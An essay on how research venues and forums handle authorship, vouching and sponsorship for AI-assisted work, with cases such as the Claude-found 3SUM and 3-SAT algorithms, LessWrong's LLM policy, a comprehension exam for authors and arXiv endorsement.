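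A model has no career, so it gains nothing from credit. Naming the model is useful because it stops people from getting credit for the model's ideas and tells readers what kinds of error to look for. Binkyte and colleagues would go further and drop the question of authorship. Some scholars they discuss regard AI as an instrument, while others accept it as a collaborator when it shapes a project's intellectual direction. Binkyte and colleagues treat it as neither and would rely on their inspection card and logs instead. This would give readers better information, but someone would still have to decide what goes on the byline, which databases index and hiring committees read.

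Naming a guarantor doesn't ensure that anyone has checked the paper. Gusev and Bernal Neira, who couldn't review most of what their agents wrote, argue that a responsible person who can't check a claim provides "a signature rather than a safeguard". This problem is serious for a guarantor with thirty AI-written papers, and much less so for one with two.

### The 3SUM and shortest-paths paper

The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three of *n* given numbers add up to zero. The textbook algorithms take time proportional to *n*² for this problem and *n*³ for finding the shortest route between every pair of *n* points in a network. Computer scientists had long assumed that neither exponent could be lowered. Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, lowered them to 1.9992 and 2.9995. The gain is tiny, but it refuted two hypotheses that many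 other results had relied on.

An internal Claude model at Anthropic found the central algorithm while working on something else. An employee had asked it to verify and improve some cryptographic constructions whose security depends on a related problem being hard. The model instead found a faster way to solve that problem, first for typical cases and then for all of them. It produced 16 million tokens with no human input during the session.

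Anthropic shared the algorithm with Alman and Vassilevska Williams in September under a confidentiality agreement. It offered them compensation and gave them access to the public version of Claude. They simplified the argument and replaced one of the model's steps with results already in the literature. They also derived a version that answers queries one at a time, and used it to refute parts of three more conjectures. Claude helped with the writing, the figures and checking details. When the paper was finished, another internal model verified its main results in Lean.

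The byline lists only the two researchers. The first page credits Claude with discovering the algorithm and states that the authors "take full responsibility for this paper". A section at the end describes how the model found the result and what the authors changed.

Alman and Vassilevska Williams would easily meet all four of ICMJE's conditions. Claude would meet the first at least as well as they do, and arguably the second, but it is left off the byline because it cannot be held accountable for the work. The Anthropic employee is a harder case. The employee chose the subject and started the session but asked for something different, so it would be hard for them to claim that they conceived the algorithm. The paper mentions the employee but gives no name.

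Human authors were also useful here for one of COPE's reasons, because they could disclose the confidentiality agreement and the offer of payment. Readers may want to know about both when a company chooses who will present its model's discovery.

Claude's share of the credit is harder to measure than the first page suggests. The authors had failed with similar approaches using other matrix identities, and Vassilevska Williams's former student Shyan Akmal had written up some of these attempts in March 2023. After the paper came out, Vassilevska Williams gave those notes to two public Claude models, together with a 1982 paper containing the right identity and a paper stating the conjectures to refute. Both models reached the main result in two prompts. Without the notes, neither could refute the conjectures in three attempts.

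This is good evidence that the notes contained an essential idea. It is weaker evidence that people were about to find the result, because Vassilevska Williams by then knew which old paper to attach. It also doesn't show where the internal model's idea came from. But it suggests that Claude's contribution was closer to making the last step than to discovering the whole algorithm. People usually earn credit for a theorem by making the last step too.

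### The 3-SAT paper

Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which OpenAI's model also refuted independently. An internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October, using 14 million tokens and no human input. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation.

Anthropic posted the paper on Hexagon, a new repository for mathematics and theoretical computer science. The entry reads "Contributed by Anthropic" and has the labels "Primarily AI-generated text" and "Human understanding: some parts". The Chinese news portal 凤凰网's *计算机领域天塌了！两大巨头同日宣布：世纪猜想ETH被证伪* (2026) reports that the paper lists Claude as its only author. Citation software that reads the Hexagon entry will credit Anthropic instead.

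| | 3SUM and shortest paths | 3-SAT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Found the core algorithm | An internal Claude model | An internal Claude model |
| Wrote the paper | Two researchers, with help from Claude | Claude and Anthropic researchers |
| Named as author | Alman and Vassilevska Williams | Claude in the paper, Anthropic in Hexagon's citation data |
| Where readers learn of the AI's part | First page and closing section | Labels and provenance statement on Hexagon |
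| Takes responsibility | The two authors, by name | Anthropic, with no individual named on Hexagon |

AI models also wrote the Lean proof of this result, and other copies of the same models reviewed it. According to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026), the paper also states that AI models compared the Lean proof with the printed one. Even if the formal proof is sound, a reader stuck on page 30 of the printed version can't tell from the Hexagon entry whom to ask.

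Anthropic can be held to account in some ways, since it would be publicly embarrassed if the paper were wrong, and it can correct or withdraw it. A company's signature therefore answers COPE's legal objection. It doesn't meet ICMJE's rule that groups may publish under a collective name only if they identify the members who take credit and responsibility. That rule matters here because a large company can apologise for a mistake without any particular person having to explain it.

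Simpler proofs soon followed the paper, and Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), Fortnow's post on the result, recommends that readers start with Ryan O'Donnell's. Meanwhile, OpenAI recruited three researchers to study its model's proof: Ryan Williams, and Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi, who had introduced the hypothesis in 1999. All three worked without payment or a confidentiality agreement, according to Novaknown.

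Someone who wants to discuss the argument with a person can now read O'Donnell's version and write to O'Donnell. The discovery and the explanation have different authors, and neither has to claim the other's work. This worked because the result was famous, and nobody will write a second exposition of an AI-found lemma that matters to only a few people.

### Signing work one did not do

Critics can object that the rule makes people sign work they did not do. If Anthropic's researchers only improved the presentation of the 3-SAT paper, they would not qualify as authors under ICMJE's conditions, which don't count writing assistance or editing alone. The model doesn't qualify either. A journal that applied the conditions strictly would have an important, correct paper with no possible author, and the easiest way to get it published would be for someone to exaggerate their part in it.

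Alman and Vassilevska Williams avoided this by doing substantial work of their own and crediting Claude with the discovery on the first page. Anyone who opens the paper can see that credit, but most people who come across a paper see only a citation. MEDLINE, the main database of medical articles, lists as authors whoever appears on the byline. If computer-science databases do the same, they will credit the refutation of the 3SUM hypothesis to Alman and Vassilevska Williams, who have said plainly that they did not discover it.

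Other researchers will be less open about what an AI system did. Gusev and Bernal Neira think that no rule requiring proof of human contribution can work, because nobody can tell afterwards whether a theorem was a person's idea. A watermark can mark only the wording of a text, which can be changed without changing the theorem. They would have institutions stop using publication counts in hiring and promotion, and judge results by whether they are correct, new and useful, and by how well they have been checked. Researchers would then have little reason to hide their use of AI.

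This would remove much of the temptation, but thousands of universities would have to change how they hire. Gusev and Bernal Neira also acknowledge that recognition is one reason people do research, and they don't know what would replace it.

Databases could deal with most of the objection through a smaller change, by recording who found a result separately from who is responsible for the paper. Claude would be listed as a finder for both October papers. Alman and Vassilevska Williams would be listed in both roles for theirs, since they found some of its results. People could then vouch for a result without implying that they discovered it. The 3-SAT paper would still need a person responsible for it, but an Anthropic researcher who had studied the proof could take that role.

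A drawback of this arrangement is that "Claude" is a product name, and printing it beside famous theorems is good advertising for the company that sells it. The entry would also leave out everyone whose earlier work the model drew on, as Akmal's notes illustrate. A database entry that gave the model, its version and the prompt would be more informative than a name in the author position, and also less flattering.

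### Venues that take AI authors

Some venues have reversed the usual rule. At Agents4Science, an online conference that Stanford researchers organised in October 2025, an AI system had to be the first author, and people could be co-authors. LLMs reviewed the papers, and human experts then assessed the best ones. The conference received more than 300 submissions and accepted 48.

*Project Rachel* tested what happens when an AI author publishes without a special venue. Its organisers created an academic identity for an AI system, "Rachel So", and published more than ten papers under that name between March and October 2025. Other researchers cited the work, and Rachel So was invited to peer-review a paper. An AI author's papers can therefore attract readers, although the invitation may show only that some journals do few checks before inviting reviewers.

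Repositories can accept more work because they have no programme to fill. When SocArXiv tightened its rules on AI, Cohen suggested that some of the authors it turned away might be more comfortable at aiXiv, a server that accepts work produced by LLMs. Hexagon accepts original and expository work at research level. Software screens every deposit, and a human moderator also looks at each one while the site is in its test phase. Hexagon does no peer review, and acceptance "is not a judgment of correctness, quality, or novelty".

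Hexagon's label for human understanding is more useful than its label for AI text. An AI-written proof that its contributor has studied for a month is very different from one that nobody has read, and a detector can't distinguish the two. The hobbyist whose agent solved a small open problem overnight could post the proof on Hexagon with an honest label, if the moderator agreed.

Hexagon's collection is still small in some fields. Its *Quantum Physics* page lists 20 works, some of which belong mainly to other subjects. One of them, by Antti Hippeläinen, gives precise counterexamples to a method for proving inequalities about entropy. Hexagon's front page has also featured an abstract whose main claim, that a continuous interval "is precisely discretized", is hard to make sense of as stated. Both works passed the same screening. Neither is necessarily AI-written, because people also post their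 own work on Hexagon.

Gusev and Bernal Neira make the best case for venues of this kind. They have results that a machine or other agents have checked but no person has read, and no established channel accepts work openly presented as unread. They can either publish as though a person had checked everything, which would be false, or hold back results that may be useful. They would prefer to publish a short record of each claim, with its assumptions and a link to any checks it has passed. Someone could write a full exposition later if people wanted one.

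The risk is that nobody reads what these venues publish. Suppose a specialist needs ten minutes to decide whether a paper is worth reading. If one paper in five is worth reading, finding one takes 50 minutes on average. If only one in a hundred is, it takes almost 17 hours, and the specialist will stop looking. A separate venue is also likely to lose its best papers, because an AI result that impresses an expert can get a human author, as the 3SUM algorithm did, and appear on arXiv. The results that remain will tend to be those that nobody wanted to sign. The 3-SAT paper is an exception, but it had a famous result and a company's publicity, so readers would have found it anywhere.

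*ProofForum* (Trombetti, 2026) proposes a site where mathematicians would examine, discuss, correct and eventually validate AI-generated mathematics. They would also work out who contributed what, which can be difficult when one person chose the problem, wrote hundreds of prompts and selected the final argument, but an AI system wrote the mathematics. A site like this would directly address the lack of readers if enough mathematicians were willing to spend time on it, but they are as short of time as referees and would get less reward for the work.

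Separate venues may depend less on human readers than journals do. An agent working on a new problem can search a thousand machine-checked lemmas in a repository and use the one it needs, even if no person has ever opened the file. An open archive of such mathematics is therefore worth having even if very few people read it. The agent could also search a thousand unchecked essays or experimental reports, but it would have to decide which to believe, and it would have little basis for judging an entry that nobody has signed or tested.

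## Vouching: what people promise when they sign a text

Vouching for a text means taking responsibility for it, whereas authorship concerns who did the work and who gets the credit. Alman and Vassilevska Williams, for example, vouch for an algorithm that they say Claude discovered. Vouching also differs from disclosure. An author can report that an LLM wrote every line and that nobody has checked the result, without vouching for any of it. An author can also vouch for every line without mentioning the LLM.

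People can also vouch for words they did not write. Lawfare, a site on law and security, calls this "adopting" the words, or knowingly putting them forward as one's own. For example, when a witness signs a statement that a lawyer drafted, it counts as the witness's evidence.

So people can still vouch for a text that an LLM helped write, but their signature is harder to interpret. People who wrote a text unaided had to spend time on it and think about each sentence, and readers could take that for granted. If an LLM wrote the draft, readers need to know exactly what the signer is promising.

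### Four promises

An author who signs a text may be making at least four promises, and can keep some while breaking others. The study of whether a chatbot abandons correct answers shows how.

| Promise | How the researcher could break it |
| --- | --- |
| I believe this | The paper calls the result "surprising", but the researcher had expected it |
| I checked this | The researcher never looked up which run the 31% came from |
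| I can defend this | The researcher can't say why the 40 ambiguous questions stayed in |
| This is worth your time | The paper takes 20 pages to report one number, and the researcher has only skimmed it |

The programmer Simon Willison (2026) has a personal rule about the first promise. Willison lets LLMs proofread blog posts and write software documentation, but personally writes any text that expresses opinions or uses "I". Even in documentation, Willison removes claims that a feature "is designed to" make the code easier to maintain, because the LLM made up that reason.

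In *LLM Acceptable-Use Policy*, a proposal for LessWrong, Gwern cares more about the second and fourth promises. People who post an LLM's answer as their own contribution should first check that its references exist and support the claims. They should also improve the text, because writing a comment should never take much less effort than reading it. Gwern adds that readers can paste a question into a chatbot themselves. That was a fair complaint about answers from GPT-4, but it applies less to the output of an agent that worked on a problem for days, because most readers couldn't easily reproduce it.

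The third promise doesn't follow from the second. The hobbyist whose agent proved a small theorem overnight could verify the proof with a proof checker and still be unable to answer questions about it. The first promise doesn't follow from the third either, since philosophers often defend arguments they only half believe.

Academic publishing depends mainly on the second and third promises. Gusev and Bernal Neira write that it assumes the author has checked the work before referees review it. Their agents produced more than they could review, so the author's check was missing, and they argue that no amount of later review can replace it. On a forum, the first and fourth promises matter more, because people go there partly to find out what particular writers think.

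### The argument that LLM text is not testimony

Testimony is a statement that someone offers to others as what they believe or have observed. TsviBT (2025), in *LLM-generated text is not testimony*, argues on LessWrong that a text from an LLM can't be this. The argument has two premises and two conclusions:

1. When people share words, they care about the mind that produced them, often more than about the words themselves.
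2. As of 2025, LLM text has no such mind behind it.
3. So LLM text can't do what human text does in communication.
4. So people shouldn't share LLM text as if someone had written it, and readers shouldn't read it as if someone had.

In support of the first premise, TsviBT says listeners expect someone who asserts something to believe it for good reasons, explain the terms if asked, and keep thinking about the subject afterwards. Listeners also remember who has been right about what, and trace claims back to their source. If David shuns Alice because Carol calls her a liar and Bob calls her a cheat, but Carol and Bob both got this from Eve, David has only one witness, not the two he thinks he has. An LLM's claims come without sources of this kind, so a reader can't tell whether ten similar posts contain ten people's observations or none.

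A commenter on the essay tested the first premise with two imaginary posts. One contains a 2,000-digit number that refutes the Collatz conjecture, which says that if you keep halving even numbers, and tripling odd ones and adding one, you always reach 1. The other contains Vietnam veterans' accounts of human rights abuses, collected in nursing homes. If an LLM wrote both, the number is as valuable as before, because anyone can check it, but the accounts are worthless. So the premise holds only for texts that readers have to take on trust.

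Most forum posts contain some of each. The same commenter brought up a post that Buck had used Claude to write and that LessWrong's moderators had picked out for readers. It included the remark that Buck had spent a lot of time online unsupervised as a teenager, "and it was basically great for me". This looked like the sort of sentence an LLM might invent. Buck then published the original draft, which contained the remark word for word. The testimony was genuine, but readers couldn't tell that from the finished post.

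The second premise drew more criticism. TsviBT had written that no mind behind an LLM's text "is carrying out investigations". Commenters replied that GPT-5 does investigate when it works through a scientific problem, looks things up and corrects its own code. TsviBT answered that "investigations" meant the kind that produce new and interesting concepts. One critic called this a private definition, and would have accepted the milder claim that LLMs don't consistently seek out new concepts. A year later, after Claude models found the 3SUM algorithm and refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, even TsviBT's narrower claim is hard to defend. TsviBT's point about time has held up better. A reader who writes to a human author next year may hear how the author's view has changed, whereas the session that produced an LLM's text has usually ended by the time anyone reads it.

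TsviBT also argues that there is never a good reason to post LLM text as one's own. If the text contains a surprising claim that you haven't investigated, you don't know that it's true. If you have investigated it, you can write something better yourself. If nothing in the text is surprising, there is no reason to post it. Mills (2026), in *Don’t Let LLMs Write for You*, agrees about the case where you have investigated, because anyone whose thinking is clear can write the text. Stafiniak (2026), in *In Defense of Writing With an LLM*, a reply co-authored with Claude, grants that writing with an LLM can fail in the ways Mills describes but defends one form of it.

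The argument is weakest in the second case. A researcher can understand a result and still write poor English or lack the time to write it up. TsviBT would rather read a clumsy text by a person than a smooth one by an LLM, because the clumsiness shows how the person thinks. Some readers will share that preference, but those who only want to know the result may not.

TsviBT's suggestion that people just post the prompt has a similar limit. It works for a two-sentence prompt, but a commenter pointed out that if the text came out of a three-hour conversation, neither a reader nor another LLM could reconstruct it from the prompt.

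### The moderators' weaker claim

LessWrong's moderators cite the essay as a reason for their rules but don't rely on its second premise. *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)* argues that it is enough that somebody else produced the text. A moderator repeated in the comments that the policy takes no position on whether LLM text is testimony. It holds only that the text isn't the poster's own testimony. TsviBT says this would still be true in a future where LLMs do have minds.

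This version doesn't depend on what goes on inside an LLM, so it won't become outdated as models improve. It also explains the harm. People usually object to plagiarism because it steals credit, but the moderators add that it misinforms readers about what the writer believes. For example, a reader might ask why an author is so confident of a claim, and the author might reread the sentence, notice that the LLM wrote it, and realise that they aren't confident of it.

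Srivastava (2025) argues in *Large Language Models Threaten Language's Epistemic and Communicative Foundations* that LLMs can separate words from human thought, which erodes accountability for what the words say.

However, the weaker claim doesn't establish the rule without a further premise. The witness who signs the lawyer's draft didn't write it either, but it is still the witness's testimony if the witness believes each statement in it. Witnesses read a two-page statement carefully because lying in it is a crime. If people read LLM drafts as carefully before posting them, the drafts would become their testimony too. The case for the rule therefore depends on the premise that most people don't read them that carefully, and the moderators do claim this.

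### LessWrong's rules for human authors

The first version of the rules, *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong* (March 2025), barred first-time writers from using any AI text. Established users could write with an LLM if they added significant value to its output, met a high standard of quality and vouched for everything in the result. They could not include anything they couldn't verify, hadn't verified or didn't understand. As a rough guide, they were to spend at least one minute on every 50 words.

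For a 3,000-word post, that comes to an hour. At 250 words a minute, one reading takes 12 minutes, so the guideline allows for five readings, or fewer readings and a good deal of editing. About 12 minutes would satisfy Gwern's principle that writing shouldn't take much less effort than reading.

The policy also told authors to avoid "the stereotypical writing style of an AI assistant". One user read the rules as allowing an author to give an LLM a vague prompt and then proofread the result. The user was told that such a text would almost certainly fail the style requirement, and answered that an author could simply tell the LLM to write in a different style.

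A year later the moderators judged this version a failure, mainly because of the rule about style. They had acted on style because they could see it, whereas they couldn't see how many minutes an author had spent on a post or what the author had verified. In the March 2026 update, they conceded that the policy had become a de facto ban on LLM writing, which they had enforced fairly consistently against new users and "very inconsistently" against existing ones.

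The update replaced the minutes and the rule on style with labels. Authors must put "LLM output" in a block that names the model, or in a collapsible section that contains nothing else. The definition is broad:

| Needs a label | Doesn't need a label |
| --- | --- |
| Text that an LLM wrote | Text that a person wrote and an LLM lightly edited |
| Text that a person wrote and an LLM substantially edited | A person's own text about facts, arguments or examples found with an LLM's help |
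| Text that an LLM wrote and a person then edited | Computer code |

To enforce this, the site now automatically rejects any post whose unlabelled text scores above a threshold on an AI detector. Previously, it did this only for new users' posts. The moderators also lowered the threshold. A new user's post is still unlikely to be approved if it consists mostly of labelled blocks. AI agents need a human collaborator to vouch for their posts, except in rare cases.

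The moderators disagreed about how visible the blocks should be. Only a small header, a closing mark and a different typeface distinguish them from ordinary text, and several readers missed these signs or thought that the block ended after one paragraph. One moderator defended this design because a more obtrusive block would discourage authors from labelling their text. Another wanted the blocks to look like quotations, so that someone skimming the post wouldn't mistake them for the author's own words. This moderator also worried less than the others about false "I" statements and more about the implied promise that each sentence is a worthwhile part of the conversation.

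These rules apply mainly to wording rather than research. Some readers thought research should be the priority. One of them cared much more about whether an LLM had supplied the facts than about whether it had written the sentences. The discussion included the example of a post about solar storms that the moderators had featured. Readers had objected to the author's use of LLMs for research, and an expert had reportedly found the plasma physics in it "mostly wrong". A moderator who had defended the post then conceded that it probably had more errors than it should, but still thought that most complaints about the LLM were irrelevant. If checking the facts is what matters, an author can follow every labelling rule and still fail readers.

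### Hard cases

Neel Nanda, who studies what happens inside AI models, often dictates a rough draft, gives Gemini the recording and samples of earlier writing, and edits what comes back. The 2026 rules seemed to require a label on any entire post written this way, including several that had been popular on the site. The moderators said they hadn't been thinking of transcription, and that dictated posts need no label if the editing afterwards is light. They also approved of Nanda's suggestion that the rules say "written or dictated". The four posts Nanda linked to had all scored zero on the site's detector.

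This exception makes sense if the reason for the rules is testimony, because a person who dictates a draft has already said what they think. But it depends on how complete the dictation is. A second user, who was writing a long series by the same method, first said the results were about as good as their normal writing, but later reread the cleaned-up transcripts, found them useless and started again by hand. The user mostly blamed the dictation, which hadn't been detailed enough to explain complicated ideas.

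Heavy editing is a harder case. Suppose an LLM drafts a post and the author spends ten hours on it, changes two thirds of the sentences and endorses the rest. Under the definition, the post is still LLM output, however much a person edits it. TsviBT is more lenient and accepts that the objection gets weaker the more the author changes. TsviBT also suggests a useful test of whether someone has really checked a sentence, which is to ask whether they would have changed it if it had been wrong. An author who passes this test for every sentence has vouched for the text in any ordinary sense. Some authors also switch between their own words and the LLM's within a paragraph, and a moderator admitted that the blocks don't suit this way of working.

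Under the rules, text no longer counts as human if its author "borrows language" from an LLM. One user had described a mental experience to an LLM and wanted to use its phrase for it, "having reached equilibrium", in a post. Another pointed out that people who talk to LLMs every day will pick up terms from them and forget where they came from. The moderators replied that they meant whole phrases, such as the headings that chatbots often write, and that single terms were fine. This distinction is sensible because a term becomes the author's own once they can explain it, and people have always picked up vocabulary from others.

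Human ghostwriting is a problem for the reasoning behind the rules. If text isn't a person's testimony when someone else produced it, a post by a hired writer is no more the client's testimony than one by an LLM, yet the labelling rule covers only LLMs. A commenter on TsviBT's essay thought that nearly the same objections applied to both, and that ghostwriting had never been a problem because ghostwriters cost so much more. That is a practical reason to treat the two differently, since a forum can tolerate a few ghostwritten posts a year but not dozens of AI-written ones a week. It also suggests that the rule is more a response to the volume of bad posts than the moderators' argument about testimony implies.

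The definition also doesn't mention translation by an LLM. Read literally, the rule on substantial revision would probably cover the paper translated from Portuguese, even though the researcher believes, has checked and can defend every claim in it.

### "As much as if I'd written it myself"

Nanda proposed replacing the blocks with a declaration: an author who had used an LLM could state that they stood behind the post as firmly as if they had written every word. A moderator replied that people can't be trusted to judge this correctly, especially as LLMs become more persuasive. New users put such statements in their posts every day and still submit slop. Established users with high scores got it wrong less often, but still too often. The EA Forum also received low-effort posts whose authors claimed to have edited and endorsed them.

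Readers learn very little from a declaration that almost anyone is willing to make. Suppose 10% of the people who submit LLM-written posts have checked them carefully. If 90% of the careful people and 80% of the careless ones add a declaration vouching for the text, a post with the declaration has an 11% chance of coming from a careful person, compared with 10% for all posts. The careless people needn't be lying. They may have read a fluent text, found nothing to object to, and mistaken that for agreeing with it.

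However, the moderators see the cases in which someone vouched for a bad text but miss the successes, because nobody notices heavy LLM use when the result reads like the author's own work. One participant was puzzled at never having noticed LLM-heavy writing done well, since it ought not to be difficult. Such writing may be rare or just hard to spot, but Nanda's posts suggest that at least some exists.

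The moderators objected to letting authors judge for themselves whether they met Nanda's standard, not to the standard itself. One moderator called it roughly the real test for whether a text belongs in a block, and offered to check posts privately before publication and exempt authors who met it. A private check is a reasonable compromise for a forum with a few hundred serious authors, but the moderators would still need a way to find out whether an author stands behind a text.

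### Testing whether authors understand their papers

In *greCAPTCHA*, Payan, Gyevnár and colleagues (2026) propose an exam to test whether authors understand their own paper. The name combines the GRE, an American graduate admissions exam, with CAPTCHA, the puzzles websites use to keep out bots. They point out that a signed declaration records that someone has accepted responsibility for a paper, but doesn't show that they understand it well enough to exercise that responsibility. Their exam measures what they call "capacity to verify", the knowledge and reasoning a person needs to assess the claims, methods and evidence in their part of the work.

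The author uploads the paper and describes what they contributed. An LLM then writes questions about that contribution and a marking scheme. The author answers under supervision, and the LLM marks the answers. Supervision matters because an author who gets the same questions by email can have a chatbot answer them. There are four types of question:

| Type | What the author has to do | A possible question about the chatbot study |
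| --- | --- | --- |
| Planted error (multiple choice) | Pick out the true version of a detail | How many ambiguous questions did the test include? |
| Unstated rationale | Justify a choice that the paper doesn't explain | Why object to every correct answer instead of a random half? |
| Background knowledge | Explain a concept that the paper takes for granted | What does a confidence interval tell you, and why does it matter here? |
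| Failure mode | Describe conditions in which the finding would not hold | What sort of user might get a very different result? |

Payan and colleagues tried this on 31 researchers in Pittsburgh, most of them PhD students. Each had 15 minutes to answer eight questions about one of their own papers, and another 15 to answer eight about a stranger's paper, which they had received the day before. They didn't know exactly what the test was for.

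Participants scored an average of 49.7 out of 100 on their own papers and 27.2 on unfamiliar ones. The area under the curve, which measures how well a test separates two groups, was 0.90, meaning that a randomly chosen own-paper score would be higher than a randomly chosen unfamiliar-paper score about 90% of the time. The multiple-choice questions alone did little better than chance, at 0.595 where chance is 0.5. Participants could find the answers to these questions by searching the PDF. Without them, the overall area under the curve rose to 0.934.

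One participant, who had asked an AI to explain the stranger's paper beforehand, scored 1.3 on it and 51 on their own paper. Another, who prepared for five minutes and recognised the stranger's paper as relevant to their research area, scored 50.6 on it and 53.1 on their own.

Payan and colleagues found no significant difference between participants whose unfamiliar paper came from their own field and those whose paper came from another. They take this as a sign that the test measures knowledge of the particular paper and not just of the field. With 16 people in one group and 15 in the other, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. They reply that the same sample was large enough to show a difference between participants' own papers and unfamiliar ones. However, that difference was much bigger, so it was easier to detect.

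The test is not accurate enough to be grounds for rejecting papers. At best, it wrongly classed about 20% of genuine authors as non-authors. If a conference tested 1,000 authors and 100 of them didn't understand their papers, about 180 of the other 900 would fail. Even if the test caught all 100, nearly two thirds of the people who failed would be genuine authors. Payan and colleagues accept that a low score shouldn't by itself count as proof of a violation.

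They blame most of these errors on the marking. Of the 31 participants, 23 were unsure how much detail the test wanted, and 16 disagreed with some of the marks. One scored 22.9 on their own paper after losing marks under the marking scheme for their account of something they had devised ("I made this up myself"). Three got questions about parts that a co-author had done, and others ran out of time. Clearer questions, more time and an option to answer "I didn't work on this part" would probably help with all of these problems.

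Some of the low scores were accurate, however. One participant scored zero on the background questions about their own paper and admitted they had never fully understood the statistics, which a mentor had helped with. So some human authors also sign papers they can't fully defend, and a venue that adopted the test would have to decide what to do about them.

The study also didn't test the people venues worry about most, because it compared authors with strangers who had little reason to prepare. Someone who had an LLM write a paper and knows an exam is coming could spend a weekend studying the paper. If they then pass, they can defend the paper, which is the third promise. Payan and colleagues regard such studying as a benefit. Passing shows much less about the other promises, because an author who understands a paper may not have checked it and may even have invented the data.

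An exam would also change who submits. In the earlier example, a weak author expected a gain worth 10 hours of work from a paper that took 2 hours to write. If unprepared authors fail the exam nine times in ten, the expected gain falls to one hour, so the author doesn't submit. An author who could be sure of passing after three hours of study would still submit, but would at least understand the paper. The exam would burden strong authors too. One participant said they would have to be "really invested" in a conference to take a half-hour test for it, but added that this might be a good thing, given how many papers conferences receive.

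A forum can't give every author a supervised exam, and it rarely needs to. When a detector flags a post but the author still vouches for it, a moderator could ask for a ten-minute call and ask why the author made a particular choice in the argument and when its conclusion would fail. Participants in the study found these two types of question the most probing, and a moderator asking them aloud could accept a good answer that a marking scheme didn't include.

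## Sponsorship: admitting newcomers and AI agents on another person's word

Sponsorship means vouching for another author, human or AI, so that the author may submit. It can save a venue much of the time it would spend examining authors, because the sponsor already knows them. A sponsor usually promises less than someone who signs a paper, and may not have checked whether the paper's claims are true.

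Sponsorship helps only if the sponsor knows something that the venue doesn't. Suppose a fifth of the newcomers who want to post on a preprint server have serious work. If a supervisor who has worked with them sponsors 90% of the serious ones and 10% of the rest, 69% of those sponsored have serious work. If a stranger who skims each paper sponsors 90% of the serious ones and half of the rest, the share is only 31%. If a sponsor approves every request, it stays at 20%.

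The sponsor also needs a reason to act on that knowledge, because approving a student takes a minute and refusing is awkward. Let *b* be what the sponsor gains by approving, *p* the chance that the work is bad, *d* the chance that the venue traces bad work back to the sponsor, and *L* what the sponsor then loses. The sponsor approves when *b* > *pdL*, so a sponsor with nothing to lose (*L* = 0) approves everyone. If *b* is worth 1 hour of work, *d* is 0.2 and *L* is 20 hours, the sponsor approves anyone whose work has less than a 25% chance of being bad.

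With an AI agent, the whole deterrent has to fall on the sponsor. But a person who runs an agent can know more about its paper than a supervisor knows about a student's. In the study of whether a chatbot abandons correct answers, the person running the agent could have seen the analyses that gave 19% and 22% before the 31% went into the draft.

### arXiv endorsement

Authors need an endorsement before they submit their first paper in an arXiv category. An endorser must have posted a certain number of papers in the same area between three months and five years ago. arXiv sets the number so that anyone who has been active in a field for a few years should qualify. In computer science the number is three, according to *Public ML Community Post*, a machine-learning forum post in which an author asks for an endorsement.

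The author starts a submission to arXiv and receives an email with a six-character code to pass on to an endorser. A link on each abstract page shows which of that paper's authors can endorse. The endorser enters the code and approves or refuses, and arXiv records a refusal as a negative vote. It keeps the decision private, even from the author.

arXiv asks endorsers either to know the author or to see the paper. They needn't read it in detail or check that it is correct. They should refuse if the author doesn't know the basic facts of the field, or if the paper has no connection with current work in it. An endorser could properly approve the hobbyist whose agent proved a small theorem overnight, provided the hobbyist knew the basics. The hobbyist would still have to take responsibility for the proof as its author.

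An endorsement applies to a person and a category, so it covers later papers the endorser has never seen, though moderators still screen each paper.

Until January 2026, most newcomers didn't need anyone to vouch for them, because an email address from a university or research institute was enough. When Ginsparg's son asked a chatbot whether submitting a paper without any expertise was a problem, the chatbot recommended registering with an institutional address. Singh points out that alumni and hospital staff also have such addresses, so having one was weak evidence of research experience even before chatbots began recommending it. Ginsparg told Singh that the surge came mainly from new authors, not from established ones who had lowered their standards.

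On 21 January, arXiv stopped accepting the address alone. Authors who had already posted in the same section were exempt. The science journalist Jones (2026) reports that Ralph Wijers, an astronomer speaking for arXiv on the change, described a growing number of fraudulent submissions.

Some newcomers can still avoid asking for an endorsement. In mathematics, *Math Endorsement* offers automatic endorsement to people who have an institutional address and have claimed a paper that a co-author submitted. A doctoral student can therefore post alone after claiming a joint paper that a supervisor submitted. The supervisor has in effect sponsored the student, and has more at stake than an ordinary endorser because the supervisor's name is on the paper.

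Before the change, Singh had called for discussion of a more demanding version, in which a co-author or colleague would vouch for the reasoning in every first paper. These sponsors would catch more bad papers, but checking an argument can take hours, so fewer people would do it for a stranger.

Submissions to arXiv have kept growing under the new endorsement rule. Singh reports 26,000 in September 2025, and Times Higher Education reported a much higher figure, a record, for October 2026. This is weak evidence against endorsement, because the rule affects authors who are new to a category and doesn't address the rise in submissions per author that Boboris described. A better test would compare how often moderators rejected newcomers' papers before and after January, but arXiv doesn't appear to have published those figures.

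### Endorsing strangers

Authors who don't know an endorser have to find one. Kasper Østerbye wrote to a mailing list for users of Pharo, a programming language, to request endorsement for arXiv's section on computation and language, and attached a first paper (Osterbye, 2026). Any qualified subscriber could have approved the request by following a link. Other authors post their endorsement codes on public forums. One form letter requesting endorsement still had a blank where the sender should have mentioned the recipient's work.

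The software researcher Monperrus receives many endorsement requests, and more since generative AI became common. Before endorsing a stranger, Monperrus requires a LinkedIn profile with a verified identity and the complete paper. Monperrus skims the paper, then runs it through an automated AI review for basic soundness, clarity and fit with the subject.

This is far more careful than clicking a link, but arXiv could verify identities and run an AI review itself. Only the skim draws on Monperrus's expertise, and an arXiv moderator would skim the paper anyway. When the endorser is a stranger, endorsement mostly moves the work from arXiv's volunteers to other volunteers. That may still be worthwhile, because potential endorsers far outnumber moderators.

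### LessWrong's rule for AI agents

The *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong* lets an AI agent co-write a post and even submit it, but only with a human who puts substantial thought, effort and time into the post and vouches for it. The primary author must be an existing human account. LessWrong kept this rule when it changed its policy on AI text in 2026.

The sponsor's account gives moderators someone to hold responsible. Someone who sponsors a thousand agents risks one reputation on all of them, and can't simply open a disposable account for each. The required effort also limits how much one person can sponsor. LessWrong used to suggest that human authors spend an hour on a 3,000-word post. At that pace, a thousand such posts would take 25 working weeks. But moderators can't see how long a sponsor spent, so they have to infer it from the posts.

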